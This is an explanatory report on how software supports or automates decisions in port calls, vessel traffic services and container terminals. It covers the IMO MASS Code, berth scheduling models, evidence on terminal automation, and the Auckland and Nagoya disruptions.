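# Decision Support and Autonomy in Ports, Vessel Traffic Services and Ships

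## Who decides in a port call, and what software does

A port call is a ship's visit to a port, from arrival to departure. During a call, people in half a dozen organisations decide how fast the ship approaches, which berth it takes, how it keeps clear of other traffic and which container comes off first. Software now helps make most of these decisions. It assigns jobs to cranes and vehicles in container terminals, warns shore-based traffic centres of possible collisions and steers a small number of ships.

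Software's part in these decisions varies widely. Decision support is software that informs, warns or recommends while a person remains free to decide otherwise. An autonomous system chooses and acts without waiting for a person. Much maritime software falls between the two, and a ship encounters most of this range on its way from the open sea to a berth and back out.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, writes the international safety rules for ships. A ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, is mainly responsible for applying them to that ship. Neither normally has anyone on the bridge or the quay during a port call. People at shipping companies, terminals, port authorities and pilot organisations make the decisions, and each controls part of the port call.

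### From the open sea to the berth

A typical example is a container ship a little over 300 metres long, crossing an ocean on a scheduled service. The master commands the ship and is responsible for its safety, but does not usually choose its speed. In the large container lines, a fleet centre ashore chooses it, according to the International Harbour Masters Association's *Port Call Optimization (PCO) Guide* (2026), which ports and shipping bodies drew up to standardise the data they exchange. Fleet centres may plan in three cycles. A four-week cycle produces a rough schedule that includes the ocean crossing, a two-week cycle adds detail from the terminals' berth plans, and a daily cycle settles fuel, provisions and similar services. Software forecasts arrival times and compares the fuel cost of different speeds, and the planners have hours or days to consider the results. The speed instruction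 then usually reaches the ship by email or telephone, and the master must agree to it.

Meanwhile a berth planner, often at the terminal, decides when and where the ship will tie up, and a port planner, often in the harbour master's office, decides when it can come in. Both settle times with the ship's manager in a fixed sequence. The manager sends an estimated time, the planner replies with a requested time, and this becomes the planned time once the manager accepts it. Before requesting a time at the pilot boarding place, the port planner has to consider the sailing time to the berth, clearance from customs, immigration and health authorities, the ship's dimensions, tide and weather limits, whether the berth and fairway are free, and whether pilots and tugs are available.

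Software could check much of that list in moments if the parties shared their data, but they often do not. The port planner is often a public body and the berth planner a private company. According to the *Port Call Optimization (PCO) Guide*, terminals hold data back when it is commercially sensitive, when the benefit looks too small, or when staff would have to type it in twice. The guide therefore asks ports to publish only the planned times of arrival at the pilot boarding place and departure from the berth. IMO GreenVoyage2050 (2026), an IMO project on shipping's emissions, reports that practical port-to-port trials have tested the guide's data sets.

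Nearer the coast, the ship enters the area of a vessel traffic service (VTS), a shore centre that monitors ships, informs them and may instruct them. Its operators rely mainly on radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Radar measures an object's direction, distance and movement from its radio echo, whether or not the object cooperates. With AIS, a ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio, so operators get names that radar cannot supply, but only for ships that transmit. In *LEAS* (2025), a paper on a prototype warning system for German traffic centres, Stach and Koch also list voice radio, cameras and radio direction finders. They know of no system that fuses all of these into one picture, so operators do it mentally.

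Suppose a ferry now crosses ahead. From the two ships' positions, courses and speeds, software on the bridge and ashore can calculate the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time until they reach it. The officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation at that hour, or the master decides what to do. They follow COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which set out who gives way and how. The time available for a decision has shrunk from days to minutes. Two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each close a gap of six nautical miles in 12 minutes, and a large ship has to start its turn well before then. The VTS operator can call either bridge by radio but cannot steer either ship.

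A pilot boards outside the port. Pilots know the local channels, currents and traffic, and they normally take over the conduct of navigation while the master stays in command. Before the pilot boards, the master may have only a provisional plan for the passage to the berth. The UK P&I Club's *International Best Practices for Maritime Pilotage* therefore recommends that they exchange information about the pilot's intentions and the ship's characteristics as soon as possible after boarding. Many pilots carry a portable display that predicts where the ship will be over the next few minutes. In a narrow channel with a cross-wind, some corrections have to come within seconds.

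Job titles don't reliably show who decides what in a port call, because the same organisation can have several roles. Under the IMO definitions used in the harbour masters' guide, a VTS can be the berth planner, the port planner, a provider of nautical services or an authority that clears the ship to enter.

### At the terminal and out again

For planning purposes, the ship has arrived at the berth when the first mooring line is secure. The terminal operator then makes the decisions about its cargo. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that in the United States the operator may be the port authority itself or a private company leasing the site. GAO divides automation technology into two groups. Process automation tracks containers, plans their movements or passes on information about them; a common example is an automated gate that reads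 truck and container details. Automated cargo handling equipment lifts and carries containers. All ten of the largest US container ports had process automation in at least one terminal, and four had automated handling equipment.

The terminal operating system is the software that plans and dispatches most of the movement of cranes, vehicles and containers in a terminal. Staff still shape the plan before the ship arrives, and they may have a day or more to do so. Dispatching allows much less time, because a crane that moves 30 containers an hour needs a vehicle every two minutes, and a large ship keeps several cranes busy at once. A human dispatcher can monitor the jobs and step in when one goes wrong, but could hardly assign them all by hand. With some semi-automated equipment, an operator in a cab or at a remote desk guides the container through its final inches, while fully automated equipment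 needs no operator for the move.

Planning for departure runs in reverse. The cargo terminal and the fuel barge each send the ship's manager an estimated time of completion, which together give an estimated time of departure. The port planner requests a time, the manager accepts it, and the pilot, tugs and line handlers work to it. If one crane falls behind, the port planner has to check clearances, tide, fairway and tugs again. The *Port Call Optimization (PCO) Guide* adds 15 to 30 minutes for the gangway on container ships as long as this one. Then the crew releases the last line, the pilot takes the ship out, and the VTS follows it until it leaves the area.

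### Four stages of automation

Several people and programs can contribute to one decision, which a list of who decides what can hide. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided such decisions into four stages at which a machine can do work that a person would otherwise do: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

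The degree of automation matters most at the point of decision. At one level on the scale, the computer acts only if a person approves. One level up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Both arrangements involve a person, but if that person is busy with a radio call when the computer proposes a turn, the ship carries on as before under the first arrangement and turns under the second.

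IMO now uses the same four stages. In May 2026 it adopted the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, a non-mandatory safety code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analyzing it, making decisions, or implementing actions. An "agent" is the human or software that performs or supervises a control action.

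With the stages in hand, three arrangements come apart more cleanly:

- **Decision support:** software acquires and analyses information and may recommend an action, but nothing happens until a person decides.
- **Delegated control:** a person sets the goal and the limits, and software works out and performs the steps. The person supervises and can take the task back.
- **Autonomy:** software also makes the choice that would otherwise call for a person's judgement, such as which way to turn for the ferry, and acts on it.

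IMO has no category called "delegated control". It calls a process autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. The term applies to individual functions, so a ship can have an autonomous engine room and a fully crewed bridge. The Code covers individual autonomous functions even when people are on board.

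Remote operation is separate from autonomy. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. If an operator there steers by hand over a data link, a person is still steering the ship, but from ashore. If software steers while the operator watches, the ship is both remote and autonomous, and the operator's job is very different.

The table sorts some common functions by who or what does the main work at each stage.

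| Function | Acquires information | Analyses it | Decides | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning on the bridge | Software | Software | Officer of the watch | Officer or helmsman |
| Autopilot on a set heading | Software | Software | Officer chooses the heading, software the rudder angle | Software |
| Vehicle dispatch in a terminal | Software | Software | Software, unless a dispatcher changes the job | Driver |
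| Alert filter in a traffic centre | Software | Software | VTS operator, from the alerts that remain | VTS operator, by radio |
| Autonomous navigation | Software | Software | Software, under specified conditions | Software |

### Three hard cases

The autopilot is harder to classify than it looks. It compares the ship's heading with the one the officer has set and moves the rudder to reduce the difference, typically in proportion to the error and to how fast the error is changing. Nobody intervenes in that loop. On a literal reading of the MASS Code, an autopilot would therefore be autonomous, since choosing a rudder angle is a decision and moving the rudder implements it. IMO rules out this reading in the preamble, where it states that enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. A ship becomes a MASS through autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces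 functions the crew would otherwise perform.

That test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the autopilot also replaced a helmsman. In practice the flag State decides, because the Code applies only where that State's government considers compliance with other IMO instruments impracticable or insufficient. The main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), already has rules for autopilots.

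A better reason to call the autopilot delegated control is that the officer chose the heading and still has to notice the ferry. An autopilot that follows a whole route and turns at each waypoint is still executing a plan that an officer drew and checked. If an added module can leave the route to pass behind the ferry, software is doing the officer's work under COLREG. Delegated control ends at about that point, even though the rudder moves in the same way.

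In a dispatch system, software picks the job and a person does the driving, which reverses the autopilot's division of labour. A driver's screen may show only one container and one destination. The driver can refuse an unsafe job, and a dispatcher in the control room can reassign it, so the screen nominally offers decision support. But the driver cannot see the other jobs in the queue, so cannot tell whether a different order would be better, and may have to explain a refusal to a supervisor. If drivers take each job as it comes, the software is deciding the order of work.

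The label then depends on whose decision is being described. For the dispatcher, who can change priorities and watches for trouble, this is delegated control, while for the driver it is closer to an instruction. Asking who could change the sequence of jobs, and whether that person has the information and time to do it, is more useful here than asking whether a human is involved, since every vehicle has a driver.

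The alarm filter is the hardest of the three cases because it acts before any decision is made. The prototype that Stach and Koch describe divides the sea into hexagonal cells and uses past AIS data to learn which courses and speeds are normal in each. When a ship falls outside the normal range, the system raises an alert for a "noticeable" course and then checks the context. If the ship is a maintenance vessel heading for an offshore wind farm, which would explain its course, the software cancels the alert and lowers the hazard level for entering the wind farm from "warning" to "caution", the lowest of four levels.

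This filter is sensible engineering, because false alerts leave operators less attention for true ones, and engineers can inspect the rules to trace why an alert appeared or vanished. On the four-stage model, the filter only does analysis, but when it clears a ship, it also decides that the ship doesn't need a second look. A maintenance vessel whose watchkeeper has fallen asleep can have the same type, course and destination as one on its way to work. Such a vessel would still trigger a caution as it entered the wind farm, but the operator would not see the earlier warning about its odd course.

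In pre-trials with simulated traffic, the prototype detected every hazardous situation in the scenarios. This is a good result for detection, but it is little evidence of how well the system suppresses alerts. Judging that would require a count of the alerts it removed but should have kept. The traceable rules only partly solve this problem, because an operator has no reason to trace an alert that is not on the screen. So although an alarm filter provides decision support for the ships it shows, it is much closer to delegated control when it clears a ship.

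### Authority and influence

Shipping had a version of this problem long before it had software. According to the website Ship Inspection's summary of the legal position, a pilot may control the navigation, but the master keeps command and has both the right and the responsibility to intervene. An officer of the watch who doubts the pilot should ask for clarification, notify the master if doubt remains, and take any necessary action before the master arrives, according to an IMO resolution that appears in Ship Inspection's *What advice does the MCA's 2002 SOLAS V publication give*.

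The master has formal authority over the ship, but in a narrow channel at night the pilot has most of the influence, because the pilot knows the currents and is talking to the tugs. If the pilot is wrong, the master may have only a minute to realise it.

Software produces the same gap in several ways. The driver lacks information about the other jobs, and the VTS operator lacks any sign that there was something to decide. An officer who supervises an autonomous navigation system may have both the information and the right to act but run out of time. IMO defines "override" as taking over control of functions or systems under autonomous or remote operation. This fits the officer's case well but the other two badly, because a driver who declines a job takes control only of a vehicle that was already under manual control, and a VTS operator cannot take over an alert that never appeared. The Code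 would not apply to the driver or the VTS operator anyway, since it covers ships and their remote operations centres.

Someone with no authority over the ship can also influence the port call. The terminal cannot order the master to sail, but its estimate of when the last container will be aboard largely fixes the departure time, and everyone else plans around it. If software produces that estimate, an error in it can affect the plans of the pilots, the tugs and the next ship waiting for the berth before anyone thinks they have made a decision.

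Sometimes the software is right but has no influence on what the ship does. A ship that will have to wait for a berth could save fuel by slowing down, and the best speed is not difficult to work out. But most ships in the tramp trades, which carry cargo without a fixed schedule, sail under voyage charters. These usually oblige the master to proceed at the agreed speed and without unjustifiable delay, even if the ship then has to wait at anchor. Contracts with "just in time" clauses exist, but the *Port Call Optimization (PCO) Guide* reports limited uptake, because the fuel savings are small compared with the financial risk of a dispute over the cargo.

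## Schedules that direct work: planning software in container terminals

A terminal's estimate of when a ship can leave depends on four plans: where and when the ship berths, how many cranes work on it, where its containers go in the yard, and which vehicles carry them. Planners and the terminal operating system share this work, and people usually have the most say over the berth plan.

### Four plans that depend on each other

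Berth allocation fixes each ship's place and time at the quay, and quay crane assignment fixes how many cranes work on it. Xu, Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment*, treat the two as a single problem because neither can be solved well without the other. If a ship has 600 containers to move and each crane moves 30 an hour, two cranes need 10 hours and four need 5, so the number of cranes affects when the next ship can berth. In practice, doubling the cranes rarely halves the time, because they run on shared rails and cannot pass each other, must keep a safe distance apart, and may have to wait for vehicles.

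The order in which containers are stacked in the yard affects how much work it takes to retrieve them. Suppose trucks will collect containers 1, 2 and 3 in that order. If 1 is at the bottom of a stack and 3 at the top, the yard crane has to move 3 and 2 out of the way before it can reach 1. If the stack is reversed, no extra moves are needed. According to *An Enhanced Iterative Deepening Search Algorithm for the Unrestricted Container Rehandling Problem* (2025), extra moves are almost inevitable unless the stack already matches the order of collection. To limit them, an iterative deepening program first looks for a solution with a small number of extra moves and raises that number only when the search fails.

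Dispatching assigns vehicles to move containers between the yard and the quay. Poor timing leaves vehicles queuing at a crane or the crane waiting for a vehicle. *PortAgent* (2025), a paper on dispatching vehicles with a large language model, cites studies in which better dispatching raised a terminal's efficiency by up to 30%. Because 30% is the top of a range, it is a poor guide to a typical terminal's gain.

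Delays pass easily from one plan to the next. When a yard crane has to move other containers to reach the one it needs, the vehicle waits, and then the quay crane waits for the vehicle. If this happens often enough, the ship leaves late and the next one cannot berth on time.

### A small berth model

Of the four plans, the berth plan is the easiest to write out in full. The smallest useful version has one berth and known service times. Each ship *i* has an arrival time aᵢ and needs pᵢ hours at the berth. The software has to choose:

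- sᵢ, the hour at which work on ship *i* starts
- yᵢⱼ, which is 1 if ship *i* goes before ship *j*, and 0 if *j* goes first

The objective is to make total waiting time as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ)

The constraints are:

- sᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every ship, so no work starts before the ship arrives
- sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ − M(1 − yᵢⱼ) for every pair of ships
- sᵢ ≥ sⱼ + pⱼ − M·yᵢⱼ for every pair of ships

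M is a number larger than the whole planning period, say 100 hours, and it switches off either the second or the third constraint. If yᵢⱼ is 1, the M term in the second constraint is zero, so ship *j* cannot start until ship *i* has finished. The third constraint then has 100 hours subtracted from its right-hand side, so it no longer restricts anything. If yᵢⱼ is 0, only the third constraint applies, and ship *i* cannot start until ship *j* has finished.

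Xu and colleagues describe a fuller model that treats the quay as a line of a given length, so two ships can be alongside at the same time if their positions do not overlap. The model also assigns individual cranes in each time period, requires enough crane time to finish each ship's work, and can restrict starting times to suit the tide. It minimises total time in port, which includes both waiting and service time. If service times are fixed, this gives the same order as minimising waiting time alone.

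### Three ships and one berth

Ships A, B and C arrive at hours 0, 1 and 2 and need 10, 3 and 4 hours at the same berth. If the terminal serves them first come, first served, A starts at once, B waits from hour 1 to hour 10 and C waits from hour 2 to hour 13, a total of 20 hours. If it serves B first, then C, then A, B starts on arrival, C waits 2 hours and A waits 8, a total of 10 hours.

The better plan keeps A waiting outside an empty berth for the first hour, because A would otherwise block the berth for ten hours. This looks wrong from the quay. Someone who did not know B was coming would bring A in, and a planner who sees only the empty berth may be tempted to do the same.

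A's owner may disagree, because the objective counts an hour of waiting the same for every ship, but a ship that needs ten hours of crane work is probably larger and more expensive to run than one that needs three. If an hour of A's time costs more than 2.25 times an hour of the others', first come, first served is the cheapest order. The terminal would also have no reason to make A wait if A could have twice as many cranes and finish in 5 hours, because first come, first served would then produce 10 hours of waiting too.

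### How software searches for a plan

Three ships can queue in six orders, so a planner can check them all on paper. Ten ships have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Software has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

An exact solver does this with bounds. Suppose it has already found the order B, C, A, with 10 hours of waiting. If A goes first, neither B nor C can start before hour 10, so they wait at least 9 and 8 hours. That makes at least 17 hours, so the solver can discard both orders that begin with A. If C goes first, A and B cannot start before hour 6, which means at least 11 hours of waiting, so the solver can discard those orders too. The only other order, B, A, C, gives 16 hours, which proves that 10 is the lowest possible total. Real solvers use the same reasoning but get their bounds by temporarily allowing fractional values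 for yᵢⱼ. Xu and colleagues report that exact methods often become too slow for problems that are large or keep changing.

A heuristic is a rule that gives a plan quickly without any proof that it is the best one. One such rule is to take the shortest job among the ships now waiting. At hour 0 only ship A is waiting, so this rule again gives 20 hours. Metaheuristics search more widely. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a set of candidate plans, scores them, combines parts of the better ones, makes some random changes and repeats. Each candidate can be just an ordered list of ships, which a separate program, the decoder, turns into starting times and crane assignments that respect the constraints.

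In the studies of berth and crane planning under uncertainty that Xu and colleagues collected, covering 2008 to May 2026, metaheuristics made up 33.9% of the methods and simpler heuristics 25.2%. These figures describe research, not the software terminals use. The review also selected studies partly by whether they used metaheuristic, stochastic or robust methods, so the share of metaheuristics is probably higher than in the field as a whole. Many studies use private data from a single terminal, which makes it hard to tell whether one algorithm outperformed another or was tested on an easier planning problem. Xu and colleagues built a shared set of test problems for this reason.

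Reinforcement learning suits vehicle dispatch because decisions must be made too quickly for a long search. A program makes millions of dispatching choices in a simulated terminal, receives a reward when cranes keep working and containers keep moving, and learns which choices lead to rewards. Once trained, it can pick the next job almost instantly. Researchers are also applying the method to other terminal tasks. *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), for instance, concerns stowage planning, which decides where each container goes on the ship.

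The program's weakness is that it learns only one terminal's layout, equipment and rules. According to *PortAgent*, a dispatching system built for one terminal rarely works perfectly in another and more often fails entirely. Learned systems need retraining on the new terminal's data, while systems based on hand-written models need a specialist who knows both the mathematics and the site. Language models are appealing largely because they might reduce this work. Good results at other terminals are weak evidence for a buyer until the system has run on the buyer's own traffic.

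### When a ship is late

Now suppose B arrives four hours late, at hour 5. If the terminal holds the berth for it, B starts on arrival, C waits until hour 8 and A until hour 12, for a total wait of 18 hours. First come, first served would now take the ships in the order A, C, B, for a total wait of 17 hours. The plan would have halved the waiting if B had arrived on time, but with B late it does slightly worse than first come, first served.

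Most of the extra waiting comes from holding the berth, though. If C went straight in when it arrived at hour 2, it would finish at hour 6. B would then wait one hour and A nine, for a total of 10 hours.

| Order of service | Waiting if B is on time | Waiting if B is four hours late |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 hours | 17 hours |
| B, C, A | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| C, B, A | 14 hours | 10 hours |

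A planner who has to commit in advance can use the table to choose a robust plan, one that holds up reasonably well when things go wrong. C, B, A is never worse than 14 hours, and it has the lower average if B is four hours late more than one time in three. However, it adds four hours of waiting on every day that B arrives on time. Many of the methods that Xu and colleagues review similarly score each candidate plan against several possible arrival times and crane speeds, then choose by the average, the worst case or a mix of the two.

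It's usually better not to commit so early. At hour 2, with C at the entrance and no sign of B, holding the berth is better if B is less than 20 minutes away, and bringing C in is better if B is further off. An arrival forecast also becomes useful at this point. A machine-learned forecast predicts when a ship will arrive by comparing its position, speed and route with past voyages, and perhaps by taking weather and congestion into account. The forecast doesn't need to be accurate to the minute if B is three hours away, but if B is half an hour away, even a forecast with a small average error may put it on the wrong side of the 20-minute threshold.

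News of B's delay also loses value quickly. Switching to C at hour 2 gives 10 hours of waiting, at hour 3 it gives 13, and at hour 4 it gives 16. By hour 5 B has arrived, and switching would only increase the waiting. If a shipping agent knows at hour 2 that B is late but mentions it only at hour 4, three-quarters of the benefit is lost.

Replanning disrupts people who have already acted on the old plan. Pilots and tugs have their times, the terminal has called in crane crews, and trucks have slots to collect containers. Planners therefore often freeze the next few hours of a schedule, or set the software to propose a change only if it saves more than some minimum. Otherwise the schedule would reverse the order of two ships each time the forecast for B drifted between 15 and 25 minutes, to save about a quarter of an hour of waiting.

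Changing the order of ships can keep the plan more stable, and disturb the other parties less, than keeping the order. If the terminal keeps the order and holds the berth for B, all three ships start four hours later than planned, a total change of 12 hours. If it puts C first, C starts two hours early, B five hours late and A one hour late, a total of 8 hours.

A planner has good reason to override the software when they know something that isn't in its data. B's agent may have phoned to report engine trouble, or A may be carrying containers that have to catch another ship. The second case is harder to spot, because every input can be correct while the objective leaves out the connection. An empty berth alone isn't a good reason. Before bringing A in, the planner should at least check the software's forecast of the next arrivals, which should be easy to see.

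### What planners do with proposed plans

There appear to be no published figures on how often planners and dispatchers accept, edit or reject the software's proposed berth plans and vehicle jobs in ordinary work. Studies mostly compare algorithms with each other on waiting time or cost, and seldom examine what control room staff do with the resulting plans.

Some indirect evidence comes from GAO, which spoke to a few terminal operators and other port stakeholders. They said that automated equipment cannot respond to unexpected departures from its programmed operations, so a person has to step in. At some semi-automated gates, a clerk checks what the software has read. One operator tried remote crane control in its yard but went back to conventional equipment because remote control was slower and the crane operators liked it less. These accounts show that people correct and sometimes reject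 automation, but GAO does not report how often.

Even a measured rate would be hard to interpret alone. If planners change 2% of proposed berth plans, that could mean the plans are very good or that planners have stopped checking them, while a rate of 40% could mean the software is poor or that it lacks data a phone call could supply. To tell these apart, a terminal would have to record each proposal, the change and the reason for it, then simulate what would have happened without the change. A log that records only "plan rejected" does not show whether the change helped. In the example above, a planner who brings C in at hour 2 saves eight hours if B is four hours late, but if B turns up ten minutes later, the same decision adds 30 minutes of waiting.

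The count would also not show that dispatchers mostly step in when a job has visibly gone wrong, so no one has approved the jobs they leave alone.

### Measured effects of automation

Terminals have published more about productivity, but much of this evidence concerns driverless equipment and does not isolate the effect of planning software. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) summarises a 2021 review by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. The forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of global capacity, and found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location, organisation and specialisation mattered more. Automation saved labour but required more capital, so whether it made handling cheaper depended heavily on local wages. The forum thought taking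 people out of dangerous work was clearly useful, but it found little solid data on overall safety results.

GAO's 2024 findings are also mixed, and they rest mainly on interviews with 34 port stakeholders. GAO also looked for studies and performance data, but found too little research to support broad conclusions and no data on effects. Most stakeholders said process automation, such as automated gates, had improved performance. They disagreed more about automated cranes and vehicles. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another, which had spent ten years rebuilding its terminals, said automation had doubled capacity and made it the most productive in the United States, despite more frequent breakdowns.

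These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Automated cranes can stack containers more densely, so a terminal may handle more in a year on the same land even if each move takes longer. That trade-off may suit a terminal short of land better than one short of time at the quay. The cost is also easier to justify at a terminal that handles a lot of cargo. A few US ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment might be due for replacement.

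The two sources disagree about transhipment ports, which move containers from one ship to another. The forum advised such ports to automate less because their volumes fluctuate and people are more flexible than machines. GAO heard that transhipment suits automation because moving boxes between ships is simpler than passing them to trucks and trains, and officials in Singapore said this had influenced their decision to automate. Both arguments are plausible, but a transhipment port with steady volumes has the simpler work without the fluctuations, so the forum's advice probably applies best to ports whose customers can easily take their ships elsewhere.

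Newer research has not overturned the forum's conclusion. Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean. They scored each port's efficiency from 0 to 1, based on how much cargo it handled with its quays and equipment relative to the best performers, then tested whether more automated ports scored higher. A port one standard deviation higher on their automation index scored about 0.04 lower for efficiency in one version of the model and 0.08 lower in the other.

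This is weak evidence that automation reduces efficiency. Tsagkaris and Moschovou warn that the regression shows associations, and 20 ports are few for a model with up to four explanatory variables. The index is an even bigger problem. Its five criteria included investment in automation and participation in innovation projects, so a port could earn points for equipment that was not yet moving containers. They also placed Piraeus in the less automated group because there was too little published information about it. The number of containers per ship call had a much clearer, positive relationship with efficiency.

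Terminals have continued to automate. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 terminals, or 9% of the roughly 850 of relevant size and function. Fifty are semi-automated, which in this inventory means that they automate container stacking in the yard but not transport to and from the quay. The stacking area is also the easiest part of the terminal to fence off from people.

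Managers who have automated seem reasonably satisfied, though not always for the reasons they expected. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports a study by Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, which found that managers had overestimated the savings per container, the gains with very large ships and the reduction in variability. They had underestimated the improvements in truck turnaround and emissions, while safety, their main motive, turned out about as expected. Because these managers chose to automate, they have a reason to see the results favourably, so their admission that savings fell short is more informative than their satisfaction.

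### Why Auckland gave up its driverless carriers

Ports of Auckland decided in 2016 to automate part of its Fergusson Container Terminal with driverless straddle carriers. These are tall machines that drive over a container, lift it between their legs and carry it away. The port bought 27 of them and expected annual capacity to grow from 900,000 to at least 1.6 million twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container volume. It planned to finish the conversion by early 2020. It had no spare land, so it kept the terminal running during the work.

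*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) gives the most detailed account. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body unrelated to the International Transport Forum, had warned against the project before it commissioned the report, so the report's judgments need more caution than the port figures it reproduces. The port estimated that construction alone reduced the terminal's capacity by about 20% in 2018. In a video the port released in 2019, the driverless carriers completed four moves in the time manual ones completed 12. The driverless carriers began serving container ships in 2020.

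In November that year, a carrier failed to make a turn, went over a concrete barrier and hit a container. The port took all 27 carriers out of operation. In RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, a port representative said the incident was roughly what the port might expect while it was still finding software bugs. The port moved workers to other cranes and concentrated on one ship at a time, which slowed the trucks a little but sped up work on the ships. It could do this because it still had a manual operation alongside the automated one.

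At about three in the morning on 17 June 2021, another software fault caused a carrier to swing its container into a stack. According to Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* (2021), the port said that a geofence, a virtual boundary around the automated area, had kept people out of danger. But it suspended the system because it thought a repeat could put someone at risk. A supervisor can take one human driver off the job after a mistake, but in both incidents a fault in one machine stopped the whole fleet because all 27 carriers depended on the same software.

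The split terminal created a scheduling problem too. Haworth and Smith report that between 2020 and 2022 the automated yard usually ran at less than half its capacity while the manual yard was near or over capacity. Truck drivers preferred the manual side, where they were less likely to get stuck. A crowded yard needs more reshuffling, which slows both trucks and cranes. The number of containers moved per quay crane per hour fell from about 36 in 2018 to 25 in 2021.

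The driverless carriers can't explain all of that fall, because the rate had already dropped to about 31 in the 2020 figures, before they served their first container ships. Construction work is a likely cause of that earlier drop. The pandemic also kept foreign technicians out of New Zealand, but Haworth and Smith answer that other New Zealand ports went through it without problems on this scale. This makes the project the most likely main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the software and how much to rebuilding a busy terminal.

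Three port workers died during the automation programme. Haworth and Smith accept that automated machinery did not directly cause the deaths, but they link them to management's pressure on manual crews to work faster, and report that a judge blamed management for such pressure in one of the cases. If they are right, the failing automated system also endangered the crews outside the automated area who were making up for its lost capacity.

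In June 2022 a new board ended the project. The port's chief executive, Roger Gray, said "we just couldn't make it work" (1News, *$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project*, 2022). He said the software was not stable enough and the carriers could not run at the necessary speed. The board had received two independent assessments that finishing would need significant further investment, according to Daily Cargo News. The port eventually wrote off NZ$63.1 million. Haworth and Smith put the wider cost to the port and the economy at NZ$1.2 billion, but that estimate depends on a model of shipping delays and is much less certain.

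Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, independently reviewed how the port had reached this point. The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022) reports that Binns found that the business case was inadequate and that senior managers had no part in choosing the software. According to Haworth and Smith, he also found that the project had made its acceptance tests easier to pass, for reasons he could not identify, and that the team had too few experienced people from the terminal. The former chair and chief executive reject his conclusions and blame the pandemic and workers' attitudes.

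The change to the tests is the most important of these findings, because acceptance tests are one of the few chances a terminal has to reject a whole system rather than a single plan or job. Auckland gave up much of that power before the carriers had served a ship, and did not reject the system until two years after they started.

### Nagoya without its planning system

All the container terminals at the Port of Nagoya in Japan relied on one central system, the Nagoya United Terminal System. On the morning of 4 July 2023, an employee could not get into it. An office printer then printed a ransom demand, according to ASIS International's *Japan's Busiest Port Restarts Operations After Ransomware Attack*. The system had been attacked with ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer's data until the owner pays.

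There is little evidence that staff could do the system's work by hand. Lloyd's List's *Japan's largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* reports that the attack left the port unable to load or unload containers and stopped operations for two days. Trucks could not deliver or collect containers, and heavy congestion built up around the terminals. The attack hit the computers rather than the cranes, but crane operators still needed to know which container to lift and where to put it.

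Cargo work did not resume as soon as the software was restored. Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan's Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* (2023) cites a plan to restore the system by 6 pm on 5 July and resume work at 8.30 the next morning. Lloyd's List reports that the system was back online at about 7 am on 5 July, but that several terminals were due to reopen only after 3 pm on 6 July. The first account implies a gap of about 14.5 hours between restoring the system and resuming work, and the second implies about 32 hours or more at those terminals. One likely reason for the delay is that staff had to check whether the restored records still matched the containers in the yard.

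Working by hand would have required a usable record from before the attack. A paper stowage plan might let a crew finish unloading the ship already at the berth, if there was open ground for the containers. Finding one import container among thousands is much harder, because similar containers may be stacked several high and the number on the side doesn't show when a truck will come for it. Backup lists also go out of date quickly. At a port with ten quay cranes each making 30 moves an hour, a list printed at midnight would be nearly 2,000 moves out of date by 6:30 a.m.

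## Warnings: how traffic centres detect collision risk

A vessel traffic service can carry on without its collision warnings because its operators still have radar, AIS and radio, whereas a container terminal that loses its planning system may have to stop work. German operators have studied navigation and spent years at sea, and they can usually spot a dangerous situation as a matter of routine, according to *LEAS Landseitige Entscheidungsempfehlungen für Verkehrslagen mit hochautomatisierten bzw. autonomen Schiffen* (Befort, Motz and colleagues, 2025), the final report on the German prototype that Stach and Koch describe.

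Traffic centre staff have a lot to watch, so a collision warning is most useful for an encounter that nobody is looking at. A German centre usually has one watch leader for the whole area and three to five assistants who divide it into sectors. A workstation at the Warnemünde centre can have ten screens.

### The closest point of approach

The basic calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let r be the position of ship B relative to ship A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. If neither ship changes course or speed, B's relative position after time t is r + vt, and the square of the distance between them is:

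|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

This distance is smallest where its rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², is zero. That gives the two numbers on an operator's screen:

- time to closest approach = −(r·v)/|v|²
- distance at closest approach = |r + v·time|

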